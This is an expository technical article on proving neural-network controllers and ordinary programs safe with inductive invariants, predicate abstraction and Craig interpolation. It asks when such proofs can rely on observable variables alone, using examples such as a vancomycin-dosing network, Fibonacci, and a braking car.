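# Proving learned controllers safe from observable variables, and when hidden variables are needed

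## The closed loop, safety proofs and the two kinds of variable

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that gets its behaviour from training instead of from hand-written rules. It repeatedly reads measurements and returns an action, while the world responds. Formal verification of such a controller means proving mathematically that it never causes a specified harm. Unlike testing, which covers only the situations somebody tried, a proof covers every situation that its description of the system allows. The variables in that description are either observable or hidden. An observable variable is one that an outsider can read at the controller's interface, where measurements go in and actions come out. A hidden variable is any other. Reading a controller from outside is much easier than examining its internals, so it matters how much a proof can establish using only observable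 variables.

In *Vancomycert*, for example, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to dose vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if too much builds up in the blood. Every 12 hours the network reads the drug's concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose. In engineering terms, the network is the controller, and the plant, the part of the world it acts on, is a simulated patient. Together they form a closed loop, because each dose changes the concentration that the network reads next. The proof must show that the concentration never rises above a fixed limit.

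### States, steps and invariants

A state is a list of values, one for each variable in the description. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (Rümmer, 2026), a chapter on proving software correct, specifies a system by three formulas. Init(x) holds for the states in which the system may start. Step(x, x′), the transition relation, holds when the system can move from state x to state x′ in one step. Unsafe(x) holds for the bad states. A run is a chain of steps from an initial state, and a state is reachable if some run arrives at it. A safety property is the statement that no reachable state is unsafe. *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning* (Urban, 2025) describes it as "nothing bad ever happens" and adds that one finite run is enough to refute it.

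For a neural network that steers a physical system, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write the step as

x′ = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ

where F is the plant's own motion, u(x) is the network's output, B is a matrix that turns outputs into pushes on the plant, ε is a disturbance from a permitted range and δ is the length of a time step. Because of the disturbance, one state can have many successors.

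The bluntest check writes out k copies of Step in a row and looks for a run that ends badly. If it finds one, the system is unsafe. If it finds none, the first k steps are safe and step k + 1 is still open. To cover unlimited time one needs an inductive invariant, which is a condition R on states that meets three requirements:

1. It holds at the start: every state that satisfies Init satisfies R.
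2. Each step preserves it: if R(x) and Step(x, x′) hold, then R(x′) holds.
3. It excludes the unsafe states: no state satisfies both R and Unsafe.

R holds at step 0, hence at step 1, and so on, so by induction it holds at every step. No state that satisfies R is unsafe, so no run reaches an unsafe state. R may also hold in states that no run visits, and allowing these extra states often keeps the condition short.

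A condition can hold throughout every run without being inductive. Rümmer shows this with a program for the Fibonacci numbers, which starts with a = 0 and b = 1 and at each step replaces a with b and b with a + b. The value of a never drops below zero, yet the condition a ≥ 0 fails the second requirement, because from a = 0 and b = −1 the next value of a is −1. No run reaches that state, but a ≥ 0 doesn't exclude it. Adding b ≥ 0 makes the condition inductive. No condition on a alone would work, even though the property concerns only a. If b were hidden, the property couldn't be proved this way from observable variables alone.

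The tool that checks the three requirements is usually an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. Given a logical formula that includes arithmetic, the solver decides whether any values make the formula true. It combines a search procedure for true-or-false logic with procedures for numbers and other data types. To test the second requirement, the solver looks for a pair of states x and x′ for which R(x) and Step(x, x′) are true and R(x′) is false. If no such pair exists, the requirement holds for every state, even if there are infinitely many. If the solver finds a pair, it shows where R fails the requirement. Sirman and colleagues list a solver bug among the things that could invalidate their proof.

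### Abstraction and false alarms

Guessing an invariant for a large system is hard, so people who verify such systems often simplify them first. An abstraction is a simpler system that allows every behaviour of the real one and perhaps more. Urban illustrates this with a shopping bill. Prices of €9.95, €35.85, €24.95 and €4.85 add up to €75.60, and rounding each one up gives 10 + 40 + 25 + 5 = €80. A shopper with €80 therefore knows they have enough without working out the exact sum. €78 would also be enough, but the shopper couldn't tell that from the rounded sum.

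For a system that moves through states, the standard construction sorts the states into groups and draws an arrow from group G to group H whenever some state in G can step to some state in H. Predicate abstraction sorts the states by a list of chosen conditions, or predicates. Two states go into the same group if the same predicates hold in both, so k predicates give at most 2^k groups. A proof about the groups carries over to the real system because the groups that any real run passes through form a path along the arrows. If no path leads from a group containing an initial state to a group containing an unsafe state, then no real run goes from an initial state to an unsafe one.

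A failure does not always carry over, because a path along the arrows may enter a group at one state and leave it from another, with no real run connecting the two. Such a path is called a spurious counterexample, or false alarm. Refinement splits groups until the false path disappears, and Craig interpolation is one way to find the conditions to split on.

### Four things called hidden

Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, points out that models of physical systems often contain states that nobody can fully access, and AI components that engineers know only by their inputs and outputs. Both can be called "hidden", but four uses of the word need to be distinguished because they call for different remedies.

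*Unmeasured plant state* is a fact about the world that no sensor measures, such as the temperature in the middle of a roast when the oven's thermometer measures only the air. Inspecting the controller's internals does not reveal this fact, because the controller does not contain it. A proof must either bound it with a model of the plant or allow for every value it might have.

*Controller memory* is what the controller carries over from one step to the next. Many refrigerators wait a few minutes before restarting the compressor, so two at the same temperature can behave differently, depending on a timer that the display does not show. Memory often substitutes for plant state that nobody measures. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) formalizes this link with a relation that pairs each memory value with the physical states compatible with it.

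Two systems can behave identically while storing different information. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (Lamport and Merz, 2017) describes a server that receives whole numbers one at a time and replies whether each is the largest so far, the smallest, both or neither. One version stores every number it has received, while another stores only the smallest and the largest. A user who sees only the numbers and the replies cannot tell which version is running.

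*Neurons* are the intermediate numbers inside a network. When a phone recognizes its owner's face, many neurons lie between the camera image and the decision to unlock. In a network without memory, they are hidden only in a weak sense, because the input determines all of them and anyone with the network's weights can compute them from it. Urban shows this by writing a network as an ordinary program with a variable for each neuron.

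Bounding each neuron separately can still cause false alarms, because it treats neurons that rise and fall together as if they were independent. In one of Urban's examples, a tiny network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and the task is to prove that its first output always exceeds its second. Separate bounds put the first output between 0 and 10 and the second between −4 and 4. These ranges overlap, so the proof fails. Writing each neuron as a formula in the inputs narrows the ranges to 2 to 8 and −1 to 1, which no longer overlap, so the proof succeeds.

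*Variables added for the proof* are not part of the system. A coin-operated turnstile, for example, is either locked or unlocked and keeps no count. To prove that it never lets through more people than the coins it has received, we add two tallies, coins paid and people through, and show that the number of people, plus one if the turnstile is unlocked, never exceeds the number of coins. Lamport and Merz call such additions auxiliary variables. They don't change the behaviour of the real variables, and nobody has to build them. A history variable records the past, as the tallies do, and a prophecy variable predicts the future.

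### Checking the network and checking the loop

Much of the work on verifying neural networks examines the network alone. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that reads distances from a laser scanner and moves forward, left or right. An input-output check takes one situation, such as an obstacle straight ahead, allows the readings a margin for sensor noise, and proves that no reading within the margin makes the network choose forward. It uses no model of the room. A closed-loop check proves that the robot, starting from any position in a given set and moving as the network directs, never collides with anything, which requires knowing how the robot moves.

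A robot can pass the input-output check in every listed situation and still crash, because its own actions determine which situations come up and may lead to one that was not listed. Marzari and colleagues add that small errors can build up over a long run, so a policy that is robust at every step can still end in an unsafe state.

The closed-loop check is also harder to carry out. Tools for networks alone compute linear bounds on the outputs in parallel on graphics processors, which works for large networks. Closed-loop tools must also account for the plant's equations at every time step. According to Akinwande and colleagues, tools that propagate a set of possible states forward in time lose too much precision, while tools that encode network and plant together as one optimisation problem do not scale to large networks. Their method represents the loop as a single graph with a copy of the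 network for each time step. The techniques for networks alone then apply to the whole graph, but the guarantee still covers only a fixed number of steps.

Sirman and colleagues get a guarantee for unlimited time out of an input-output check, by choosing the property with care. In their model of the body, a dose raises the concentration to a peak and then wears off, and the height of the peak is proportional to the dose. Write κ for the constant of proportionality, which depends on the patient's blood volume and on how fast the body absorbs and clears the drug, and L for the safe limit. The network then has to satisfy one inequality for every concentration c between 0 and L:

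c + κ · dose(c) ≤ L

The inequality concerns one reading and one dose, and it is linear in the network's output, so a neural network solver can check it. A separate proof in the proof assistant Rocq shows that if the inequality holds, the concentration stays at or below L after any number of doses. In other words, "the concentration is at most L" is an inductive invariant.

The concentration is the only one of the network's five inputs that appears in that invariant, so this is a proof over an observable variable. But it depends on an assumption about a hidden variable, which is any part of the last dose that has not yet reached the blood. No sensor measures this amount. If the next dose came before the last one had peaked, the reading c would not account for the drug still to come from the last dose. The theorem therefore assumes that doses are at least as far apart as the time a dose takes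 to peak. Without this assumption the argument fails, even though the network and its inequality are unchanged.

The result is also limited because the model represents the body as a single well-mixed volume, the training data are synthetic, and nobody has evaluated how well the network treats infections. As written, the theorem counts only the doses that the controller gave, not any drug already in the blood at the start. The same argument seems to cover that drug as long as its level is no longer rising.

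### Graphs and certificate functions

Abate compares two general routes to proofs for unlimited time. The first, a finite abstraction, turns the system into a finite graph of groups and arrows. A model checker, a program that explores such graphs exhaustively, then looks for a path to an unsafe group. A finite graph is enough for infinite runs because a run that never ends must keep returning to groups it has already visited. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) uses a similar discrete abstraction for an aircraft that taxies under a network's control. The drawback is the graph's size, since cutting each of n variables into ten ranges gives 10^n groups. The second route, a certificate function, needs no graph. It assigns a number to every state, and the proof consists of showing that these numbers meet certain conditions. For safety, the usual choice is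 a barrier certificate. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for one: the function is positive on every unsafe state, zero or negative on every initial state, and decreasing along the system's motion wherever it equals zero, so that no trajectory can cross from the negative side to the positive. These are the three requirements on an invariant, with "the function is at most zero" as the invariant.

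The remaining work is to find the function. In the method that Abate favours, a learner fits a neural network to sampled states, and an SMT solver searches the whole state space for a state that violates one of the conditions. The learner then trains on any such state as a further example. Kranzlmüller and colleagues build the check into training with an error measure that covers whole sets of states, so an error of zero is a proof. Certificates are more likely to work than graphs when there are many variables. But failing to find a certificate doesn't show whether the system is safe, whereas a failed abstraction at least gives a path that one can inspect and remove by refining the abstraction. The choice of variables matters equally for both. Grouping states by observable predicates merges all states that look alike from outside, and a certificate that depends only on observables must meet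 its conditions for every hidden value consistent with the readings.

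## An ordinary program: proof by interpolation

A verifier can read every variable in an ordinary program, and the program's text determines each step exactly, with no disturbances or unmeasured plant state. The hard part is finding the invariant. Craig interpolation, a technique from mathematical logic, generates candidate invariants automatically, and its definition limits which variables can appear in them.

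Rümmer introduces the technique with the Fibonacci program, which in full takes a number n ≥ 0 and runs:

```
a = 0; b = 1; i = 0
while i < n:
    (a, b) = (b, a + b)
    i = i + 1
return a
```

The goal is to prove that the program never returns a negative number. The condition a ≥ 0 holds in every run, but it is inductive only together with b ≥ 0. A person can find b ≥ 0 by looking at a state where a ≥ 0 holds but fails after the next step, and asking why no real run reaches that state. Interpolation extracts b ≥ 0 from a proof about short runs.

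### Cutting a run in two

Take the run that goes through the loop exactly twice, and give each variable a new name every time its value changes, so that a becomes a₀, a₁ and a₂. Then cut the run after the first pass. The part before the cut is a formula A:

n ≥ 0, a₀ = 0, b₀ = 1, i₀ = 0, i₀ < n, a₁ = b₀, b₁ = a₀ + b₀, i₁ = i₀ + 1

The part after the cut, together with the claim that the run ends badly, is a formula B:

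i₁ < n, a₂ = b₁, b₂ = a₁ + b₁, i₂ = i₁ + 1, i₂ ≥ n, a₂ < 0

No values satisfy both A and B, since such values would describe a run that returns a negative number after two passes. An interpolant for the pair is a formula I such that A implies I, I contradicts B, and I uses only symbols that occur in both A and B, apart from the fixed vocabulary of arithmetic, such as numerals, + and ≤. In 1957, the logician William Craig published the theorem that every contradictory pair of formulas in first-order logic has an interpolant.

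A and B share the symbols n, a₁, b₁ and i₁. The old values a₀ and b₀ occur only in A because the loop overwrites them before the cut, and a₂ and b₂ occur only in B because the program computes them after it. So an interpolant describes the state at the cut using variables that a programmer could print there. One interpolant is b₁ ≥ 1. A gives b₁ = 1, and B sets a₂ equal to b₁, so b₁ ≥ 1 makes a₂ < 0 impossible. Without the subscript, the interpolant is b ≥ 1, a condition on the program's own variables.

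That condition is not an invariant, because from a = −1 and b = 1, the next b is 0. Another interpolant for the same pair, "a₁ ≥ 0 and b₁ ≥ 0", does give the invariant. Craig's theorem doesn't distinguish between the two, because it covers only one cut through runs of one length. Every inductive invariant that proves the property is an interpolant at every such cut, but an interpolant may not be an inductive invariant, so a verifier has to check each one it finds.

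One can also cut the run at several points at once. For the Fibonacci run, Rümmer gives the conditions a + b ≥ 1 before the first pass, b ≥ 1 between the passes and a ≥ 1 after the second. Each condition, combined with the pass that follows it, implies the next. The first pass turns the sum into the new b, and the second turns that b into the new a, so the lower bound of 1 also holds for the final a. None of the three conditions is inductive, and the last is stronger than the property, which requires only a ≥ 0.

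The cut can fall between two passes of a loop or in the middle of a neural network, where the shared symbols are neurons.

### Computing an interpolant by hand

Suppose A consists of x ≤ 3 and y ≤ x, and B consists of y ≥ 5. The only shared variable is y. Rewrite each inequality so that one side is zero:

3 − x ≥ 0 and x − y ≥ 0 (from A), y − 5 ≥ 0 (from B)

Adding all three gives −2 ≥ 0, which is false, so A and B contradict each other. Adding only the two from A gives 3 − y ≥ 0, or y ≤ 3. This is an interpolant. A implies it, because it is a sum of A's inequalities, and it contradicts B, because adding B's inequality gives −2 ≥ 0 again. It also doesn't contain x, which cancelled out in the sum.

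In general, the inequalities need multipliers before they are added. Farkas' lemma, a classical result from linear programming, guarantees that if a set of linear inequalities has no real solution, one can multiply each by a nonnegative number and add them so that every variable cancels and a false statement such as −2 ≥ 0 remains. Adding only A's inequalities, with the same multipliers, gives an interpolant. In Rümmer's example, A consists of y − 1 ≥ 0 and z − x − 2y − 2 ≥ 0, while B consists of x ≥ 0 and 2 − z ≥ 0. Doubling the first inequality and adding the other three gives −2 ≥ 0. The interpolant is A's share of that sum, z − x − 4 ≥ 0, which does not contain y.

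The private variable disappears because it occurs only in A. Any such variable has a total coefficient of zero in the full sum, and B contributes nothing to that coefficient, so A's share must also be zero. Finding the multipliers requires no extra computation, because the solver already finds them when it proves the contradiction. Any inequality that the proof doesn't use has multiplier zero and so contributes nothing to the interpolant. Interpolants from proofs therefore tend to leave out variables that have no bearing on the property.

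Removing private variables can make the formula much longer. Let all numbers be integers, let A be −2 < y + 4x ≤ 0 and let B be 0 < y + 4z ≤ 2. In A, x can be any integer, so all A implies about y is that y or y + 1 is a multiple of 4. This condition is the interpolant, and it has two cases. Rümmer replaces 2 by n and 4 by 2n, and the interpolant then needs n cases. Writing n takes only a few digits, so the interpolant is exponentially longer than A and B. It becomes short again if the vocabulary includes division with remainder.

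Arrays, the numbered lists in which programs store data, cause a different difficulty. Let A be the statement that array M′ is array M with a new value at position p, and let B be the statement that M and M′ differ at two positions. The shared symbols are M and M′, so the interpolant cannot contain p. In the standard theory of arrays, every interpolant for this pair needs a quantifier in place of p, as in "there is some position and some value such that writing the value there turns M into M′". Verifiers try to avoid quantifiers because a solver may be unable to decide formulas that contain them. The known repair is to add to the vocabulary a function that returns a position at which two given arrays differ.

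### From short runs to all runs

Bounded model checking unrolls a system for k steps and uses a solver to search for a bad run. If the solver finds none, this proves safety only for those k steps. McMillan (2003), in *Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking*, showed how to use such bounded proofs to construct a proof that covers any number of steps. The algorithm below uses the notation Init, Step and Unsafe, with R for the current candidate invariant.

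1. Check that no initial state is unsafe. Set R to Init and choose a small k.
2. Ask the solver for a run of at most k steps from a state in R to an unsafe state. Let A contain R and the first step, and let B contain the remaining k − 1 steps and the claim that some state after the first step is unsafe.
3. If the solver finds a run and R is still Init, the run is real and the system is unsafe.
4. If the solver finds no run, compute an interpolant I from its proof. I holds in every state that R can reach in one step, and no state in I can reach an unsafe state within k − 1 further steps.
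5. If every state in I is already in R, then R is an inductive invariant and the system is safe. Otherwise enlarge R to "R or I" and return to step 2.
6. If the solver finds a run after R has grown, the run may begin in a state that the real system never visits. Discard R, increase k and start again.

The Fibonacci program shows why step 6 matters. To keep the formulas short, this example ignores the counter and treats every state with a < 0 as unsafe. With k = 1, B consists only of a₁ < 0, so the interpolant can't contain b₁, and the Farkas rule gives a₁ ≥ 1. R grows to "the initial state, or a ≥ 1". That includes the state a = 1, b = −1, from which the next a is −1. The solver finds this bad run from the enlarged R, and the algorithm starts again with k = 2.

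Now B also contains the second step, a₂ = b₁, and the claim "a₁ < 0 or a₂ < 0", so b₁ is a shared symbol. For an "or" in B, the interpolation rules compute an interpolant for each alternative and join the two with "and", which here gives a₁ ≥ 1 and b₁ ≥ 1. R grows to "a = 0 and b = 1, or a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1". One more round produces a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1 again, which adds no new state, so the proof is complete. The variable b entered the proof because the longer unrolling includes a step where the danger depends on b.

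Collecting the reachable states exactly would never finish, because the program visits (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and so on forever. Interpolation made this unnecessary because the solver's proof used only the lower bounds.

For a system with finitely many states, such as a circuit, McMillan proved that increasing k always leads to an answer. Once k is large enough, a state that can't reach an unsafe state within the unrolling can't reach one at all, so false alarms stop, and R can grow only finitely many times. In practice, a much smaller k was often enough. McMillan tested the algorithm on 20 properties of a Sun microprocessor design, PicoJava II, each with about 50 to 350 state variables. Interpolation verified 19 of them, while the standard method of the time, which stores sets of states as decision diagrams, verified none within half an hour.

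Programs with unbounded numbers have infinitely many states, so the proof that the algorithm terminates no longer applies. The algorithm remained mainly a hardware method for about two decades, until *Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking Revisited* (Beyer, Lee and Wendler, 2025) adapted it to software. According to Rümmer, it tends to perform well on software too, even without a guarantee of termination.

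### New predicates from false alarms

Unrolling an entire program gives the solver a very large formula that covers every branch at once. Predicate abstraction lets the solver check one path at a time, but its success depends on the choice of predicates. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR, finds predicates by trial and error. It starts with few or none, builds the graph of groups and arrows, and searches it for a path to an unsafe group. If there is no such path, the program is safe. Otherwise, the solver checks whether the real program can follow the path it found. If it can, the program has a bug. If not, the path is spurious, and the procedure adds predicates that exclude it and searches again.

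*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, the paper that named the method, applied it to a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches (one-bit memory cells). Researchers have since run the same kind of loop on neural policies.

The weak point of this loop is the choice of new predicates. In *Abstractions from proofs*, Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues (2004) took them from interpolants. A spurious path is a sequence of formulas that describe an initial condition, some steps and an unsafe end, and that cannot all be true together. Cutting the sequence at every point gives one interpolant for each point. The initial condition implies the first interpolant, each interpolant together with the next step implies the one after it, and the last contradicts the unsafe end. Once the abstraction includes the interpolants as predicates, the same implications hold between the groups, which rules out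 the spurious path. Each predicate concerns only current values at its own point and, because it comes from a proof, only what that proof used. Henzinger and colleagues call such an abstraction parsimonious.

Working out the arrows between groups is slow, because computing the successors of a set of groups can take exponentially many solver calls. On the slowest of six Windows device drivers, the tool Blast spent 7,965 of its 8,084 seconds on this step. *Lazy Abstraction with Interpolants* (McMillan, 2006) removed the step. McMillan's tool, Impact, unrolls the program into a tree of paths and labels each point of the tree with a condition, initially "true". When a path reaches an error, Impact computes interpolants for that path and adds them to the labels along it. When the label at one point implies the label at an earlier point for the same line of the program, Impact doesn't need to explore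 anything below the later point. If this eventually closes every open branch, the labels together form an invariant.

McMillan illustrates this with a loop that takes a lock, copies the variable new into old, and then either releases the lock and increases new or does neither. The loop repeats while new and old differ. The program must never take a lock that it already holds. Impact proves this with only two conditions: the lock is free at the top of the loop, and old = new on the branch that skips the release. Because old = new, that branch leaves the loop and never tries to take the lock again.

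Impact took 37 seconds on the driver that took Blast 8,084. Over all six drivers, Impact was between 5 and 218 times as fast as Blast. Part of the gap came from how Blast used its predicates. After Ranjit Jhala improved that, Impact was between 4 and 18 times as fast.

Impact also saves time by deleting assignments that can't affect whether a given path is possible. McMillan points out that this is risky, because stating the invariant may require a variable that the path never reads, perhaps even an auxiliary variable that the user added for that purpose. This problem never occurred in McMillan's tests.

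### Refinement that never ends

A program with only two variables, both visible, can defeat the whole procedure:

```
x = 0; y = 0
repeat any number of times:
    x = x + 1; y = y + 1
while x ≠ 0:
    x = x − 1; y = y − 1
assert y = 0
```

The assertion always holds because x and y rise and fall together. Suppose CEGAR starts with the predicates x = 0 and y = 0. After one increase, the abstraction records only that neither variable is zero. This abstract state also includes x = 1, y = 2, from which one decrease gives x = 0, y = 1, so the abstraction has a path to a failed assertion. The path is spurious, so the solver computes an interpolant for the point between the increase and the decrease, and it may correctly return "x = 1 and y = 1". Adding these two predicates excludes the path with one increase and one decrease. But the path with two of each still reaches a failed assertion, because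 after two increases the abstraction records only that both variables differ from 0 and 1. The next refinement adds x = 2 and y = 2, and the one after it adds x = 3 and y = 3. Each refinement removes a spurious path but leaves a longer one, so the procedure never finishes.

The condition x = y would also have been a correct interpolant in the first round, and it would have finished the proof. Each increase and each decrease preserves it, and when the second loop stops, x = 0 and x = y together give y = 0. Craig's theorem gives no reason to prefer x = y to the other interpolant. Both contain only the variables x and y, and any interpolant may use numerals like 1 and 2 because they belong to the vocabulary of arithmetic. The proof failed in the first round because the refinement didn't generalise, even though every variable the invariant needs was observable.

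Jhala and McMillan measured how common this is in *A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement*, using 13 small C programs they wrote. Most of the programs work on arrays or strings, for example by filling, copying or joining them, and all 13 have invariants that predicate abstraction can express. SatAbs and Magic, which get their predicates by working backwards from the assertion along the false path, verified none of them. Blast, with ordinary interpolation, verified eight but diverged on the other five, where the constants in its predicates kept growing. *Selfless Interpolation for Infinite-State Model Checking* (2018) points out that newer algorithms that avoid long unrollings can also go on refining forever if they refine their candidates by interpolation and the interpolants don't converge.

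Jhala and McMillan's own remedy is to restrict the language of the interpolants. They define a sequence of finite languages L₀, L₁, L₂, …, each containing the one before it, and require interpolants to come from the current one. In the simplest version, L_k allows only numerals between −k and k. The condition x = 1 is not in L₀, so on a program much like the one above, the solver has to refute the false path another way and finds x = y. The procedure moves to the next language only when some false path has no interpolant in the current one.

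This restriction guarantees success whenever some finite set of predicates would prove the property. One of the languages, say L_m, contains the whole set, so every false path has an interpolant in L_m and the procedure never needs to go beyond that language. Each round either adds a new predicate from a finite supply or enlarges the language, so the procedure must eventually stop. With this restriction, Blast verified 12 of the 13 programs, each in under 30 seconds. Proving the thirteenth requires the invariant i ≤ j ≤ 200, and Blast ran out of time before its languages had grown enough to include it.

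The theorem assumes that the solver's theory contains a quantifier-free inductive invariant over the program's variables. If every adequate invariant needs another variable, enlarging the range of numerals does not help.

Other remedies change the proof that the interpolant comes from. Terauchi and Unno's *Relaxed Stratification* loosens the language restriction so that it applies only to the solver's reasoning within theories such as arithmetic, and still guarantees completeness. Albarghouthi and McMillan (2013) look for simple interpolants instead. They observe that SMT solvers often return proofs much more complicated than the problem requires, and that a condition from a simpler proof is a better guess at the invariant. In the example above, x = y is simpler than "x = 1 and y = 1" because it is one equation instead of two. This approach is a heuristic, but it doesn't require deciding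 in advance which numerals to allow.

Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues (2007), in *Path Invariants*, address the cause more directly. They argue that refinement diverges because it treats a false alarm as a single path of fixed length, although the path came from a loop. One of their examples runs a loop n times. Each pass adds either 1 to a and 2 to b, or 2 to a and 1 to b, and at the end the program asserts a + b = 3n. If the false alarms follow the first branch, ordinary refinement produces i = 1, a = 1 and b = 2 for one pass, i = 2, a = 2 and b = 4 for two, and so on. Beyer and colleagues instead reduce the program to the statements on the false path, keeping the loop, and give the result to a separate tool that searches for invariants of a prescribed form. The tool returns 3i = a + b and a + b ≤ 3n, which exclude the false alarm for every number of passes at once. The equation also happens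 to hold on the other branch.

The same method also works on programs that ordinary predicates cannot prove safe. For example, the proof for a program that sets every entry of an array to zero and then checks them all needs the invariant "every entry before position i is zero". A single path visits only finitely many entries, so ordinary refinement adds a predicate for entry 0, then one for entry 1, and never produces a statement about every entry. An invariant generator that allows such statements can find the invariant from the loop itself. But someone has to choose the form of the invariants in advance, and the invariant a program needs may not have that form.

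## A braking car and two counters: when visible variables are not enough

In the program that counts x and y up and down, the condition x = y would have completed the proof, but refinement failed to find it. In other systems, no condition over the visible variables is enough to complete the proof, so no refinement method can help. A small example is a car braking towards an obstacle with an instrument that measures only the distance between them.

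Let d be the gap to the obstacle in metres and v the speed in metres per step, where v is always 0, 5, 10 or some higher multiple of 5. Each step does this:

```
d = d − v
v = max(0, v − 5)
```

The car starts with gap d = 40 and speed v = 15. The gap shrinks to 25, 15 and then 10, where the car stops. The safety property is that d stays positive. The gap is observable, but the speed is hidden.

Suppose a condition R on d alone were an inductive invariant that proves this. R holds at the start, where d = 40. Because R doesn't mention v, it also holds when d = 40 and v = 40. One step from there gives d = 0, so R would have to hold at d = 0, which is unsafe. Hence no such R exists. Knowing that the car's speed never exceeds 15 doesn't help, because repeated steps at speed 15 would still force R to hold at d = 40, 25, 10 and −5. Starting from 1,000 metres doesn't help either, because 67 such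 steps lead to d = −5.

The proof is short when the vocabulary includes v. Braking from speed v takes v + (v − 5) + … + 5 = v(v + 5)/10 metres. The invariant is d > v(v + 5)/10, which means the car has room to stop. It holds at the start, where d is 40 and the stopping distance is 30. A step at speed 5 or more lowers both sides by v, because the stopping distance at the new speed is (v − 5)v/10 = v(v + 5)/10 − v. A step at speed 0 changes nothing. The stopping distance is never negative, so d is always positive.

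We can also compute the speed from the gap readings. If p is the previous reading and d the current one, the car has just moved p − d metres, so its speed is now max(0, p − d − 5). The first step has no previous reading, so we set p to 60, which is what the reading would have been one step earlier if the car had already been braking. Replacing v with this expression turns the invariant into a condition on the current gap reading and the remembered previous one.

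### The exact criterion

Split the state of any system into an observable part o and a hidden part h. Forgetting h gives a simpler system over o alone:

- o is an initial state if Init(o, h) holds for some h.
- o can step to o′ if, for some h and h′, the real system can step from (o, h) to (o′, h′).
- o is unsafe if Unsafe(o, h) holds for some h.

This abstraction allows more behaviors than the real system, because the hidden value at the end of one step need not equal the value at the start of the next. For example, it lets the car finish one step at speed 10 and start the next at 40.

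A safety invariant over observables alone exists if and only if this forgetful system is safe. The first requirement on an invariant R(o) is that Init(o, h) implies R(o) for every h. Since R doesn't contain h, this means R(o) must hold whenever Init(o, h) holds for some h, which is the first requirement for the forgetful system. The other two requirements carry over in the same way, so R proves the real system safe exactly when it proves the forgetful one safe. If such an R exists, then, the forgetful system is safe, and if the forgetful system is safe, its set of reachable states serves as R.

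For the car, the forgetful system allows d to take the values 40, 25, 10 and −5 in turn. This is a false alarm, but no predicate on d can remove it. A proof for the Fibonacci program that uses only a fails for the same reason. Once b is forgotten, the next a can be any number.

Adding the previous reading p to the car's state is not enough to satisfy the criterion either. If we then forget v, the state d = 40, p = 60 still permits a step at speed 40. We must first prove the link v = max(0, p − d − 5), which is an inductive invariant that contains v. The link justifies rewriting the first line of the step as d = d − max(0, p − d − 5), and the rewritten system no longer contains v. The proof therefore needs the hidden variable only to justify this rewriting.

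### Interpolants over observables

Interpolants have a corresponding condition. Let A and B be the contradictory formulas for the two parts of a cut run. An interpolant over observables alone exists if and only if A still contradicts B after each hidden variable they share is replaced in B with its own fresh symbol.

If A and B still contradict each other, an interpolant exists by Craig's theorem, because the two formulas share only observables. If they don't, some observable values satisfy A with one set of hidden values and B with another. Any condition on the observables that A implies must hold for those observable values, so it cannot contradict B.

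Suppose the car has d₁ = 25 and v₁ = 10 after one step, and its top speed is known to be 15. If B describes one more step that ends in a collision, the contradiction remains even when the speed is chosen afresh, because a speed of at most 15 leaves the car at least 10 metres. The condition d₁ > 15 is therefore an observable interpolant. If B describes two more steps, speeds of 15 and then 10 use up all 25 metres, so no condition on d₁ alone is an interpolant. A condition on the gap can therefore explain why a short run is safe, even though no such condition explains every run.

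One can also cut the run at every point and give the hidden variables fresh names at each cut. The resulting formula describes a bad run of the forgetful system. A chain of observable interpolants exists for a run of that length exactly when the formula has no solution. A single solver call can therefore show whether removing a false alarm requires better predicates or more variables.

### A set of states and a formula for it

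The criterion concerns sets of states, whereas a verifier needs a formula, and its logic may have none for the set in question. Linear arithmetic, for instance, allows addition, comparison and multiplication by fixed numbers. It cannot define the set of all states from which the car can stop in time, because the boundary d = v(v + 5)/10 is a curve. For the single start at d = 40 and v = 15 a cruder invariant is enough:

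0 ≤ v ≤ 15, d > 0 and d ≥ 3v − 5

These conditions are all linear, and each step preserves them. A verifier limited to linear arithmetic could therefore prove this one car safe, though it couldn't express the general rule.

A richer logic doesn't help when the forgetful system is unsafe, because no set of observable states works, whatever language describes it. When the forgetful system is safe but the logic has no suitable formula, one can enrich the logic or add a variable that makes a simpler formula sufficient. Verifiers often add a variable, because a richer logic may introduce quantifiers, which they avoid where possible.

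### Two threads and two counters

A proof can also lack variables because of how it is organised. Suppose a program has two threads, parts that run at the same time, and each adds 1 to x in one uninterruptible step. If x starts at 0, it equals 2 when both have finished. The Owicki–Gries method proves such facts one thread at a time. It attaches a condition to each point of a thread, covering only variables that no other thread can change there. One common condition covers the shared variables and must hold whenever no thread is updating them.

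Here the common condition can mention only x. It cannot record each thread's position in its own code, so it cannot rule out a thread adding 1 to x repeatedly. Since the condition holds at 0, it must also hold at 1, 2, 3 and every number after that. The method therefore cannot even prove that x never exceeds 2.

Adding two counters, y and z, both starting at 0, solves the problem. The first thread sets y to 1 in the same step in which it increases x, and the second does the same with z. The common condition becomes x = y + z, and both steps preserve it. Only the first thread changes y, so its part of the proof can rely on y = 0 before the step and y = 1 after it. The same is true of the second thread and z. At the end, y and z are both 1, so x = 2. The program never tests the counters or uses them to compute x, so deleting them doesn't affect the result about x.

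The running program's state already contained this information, in the program counters that record which instruction each thread will execute next. *Control Predicates Are Better than Dummy Variables for Representing Program Control* describes the added variables as a way to encode that information without mentioning it. Control predicates, the alternative in its title, let conditions refer directly to positions in the code, as in "x is the number of threads that have passed their increment". Whether a proof needs an invented variable therefore depends partly on what the proof's language allows conditions to refer to.

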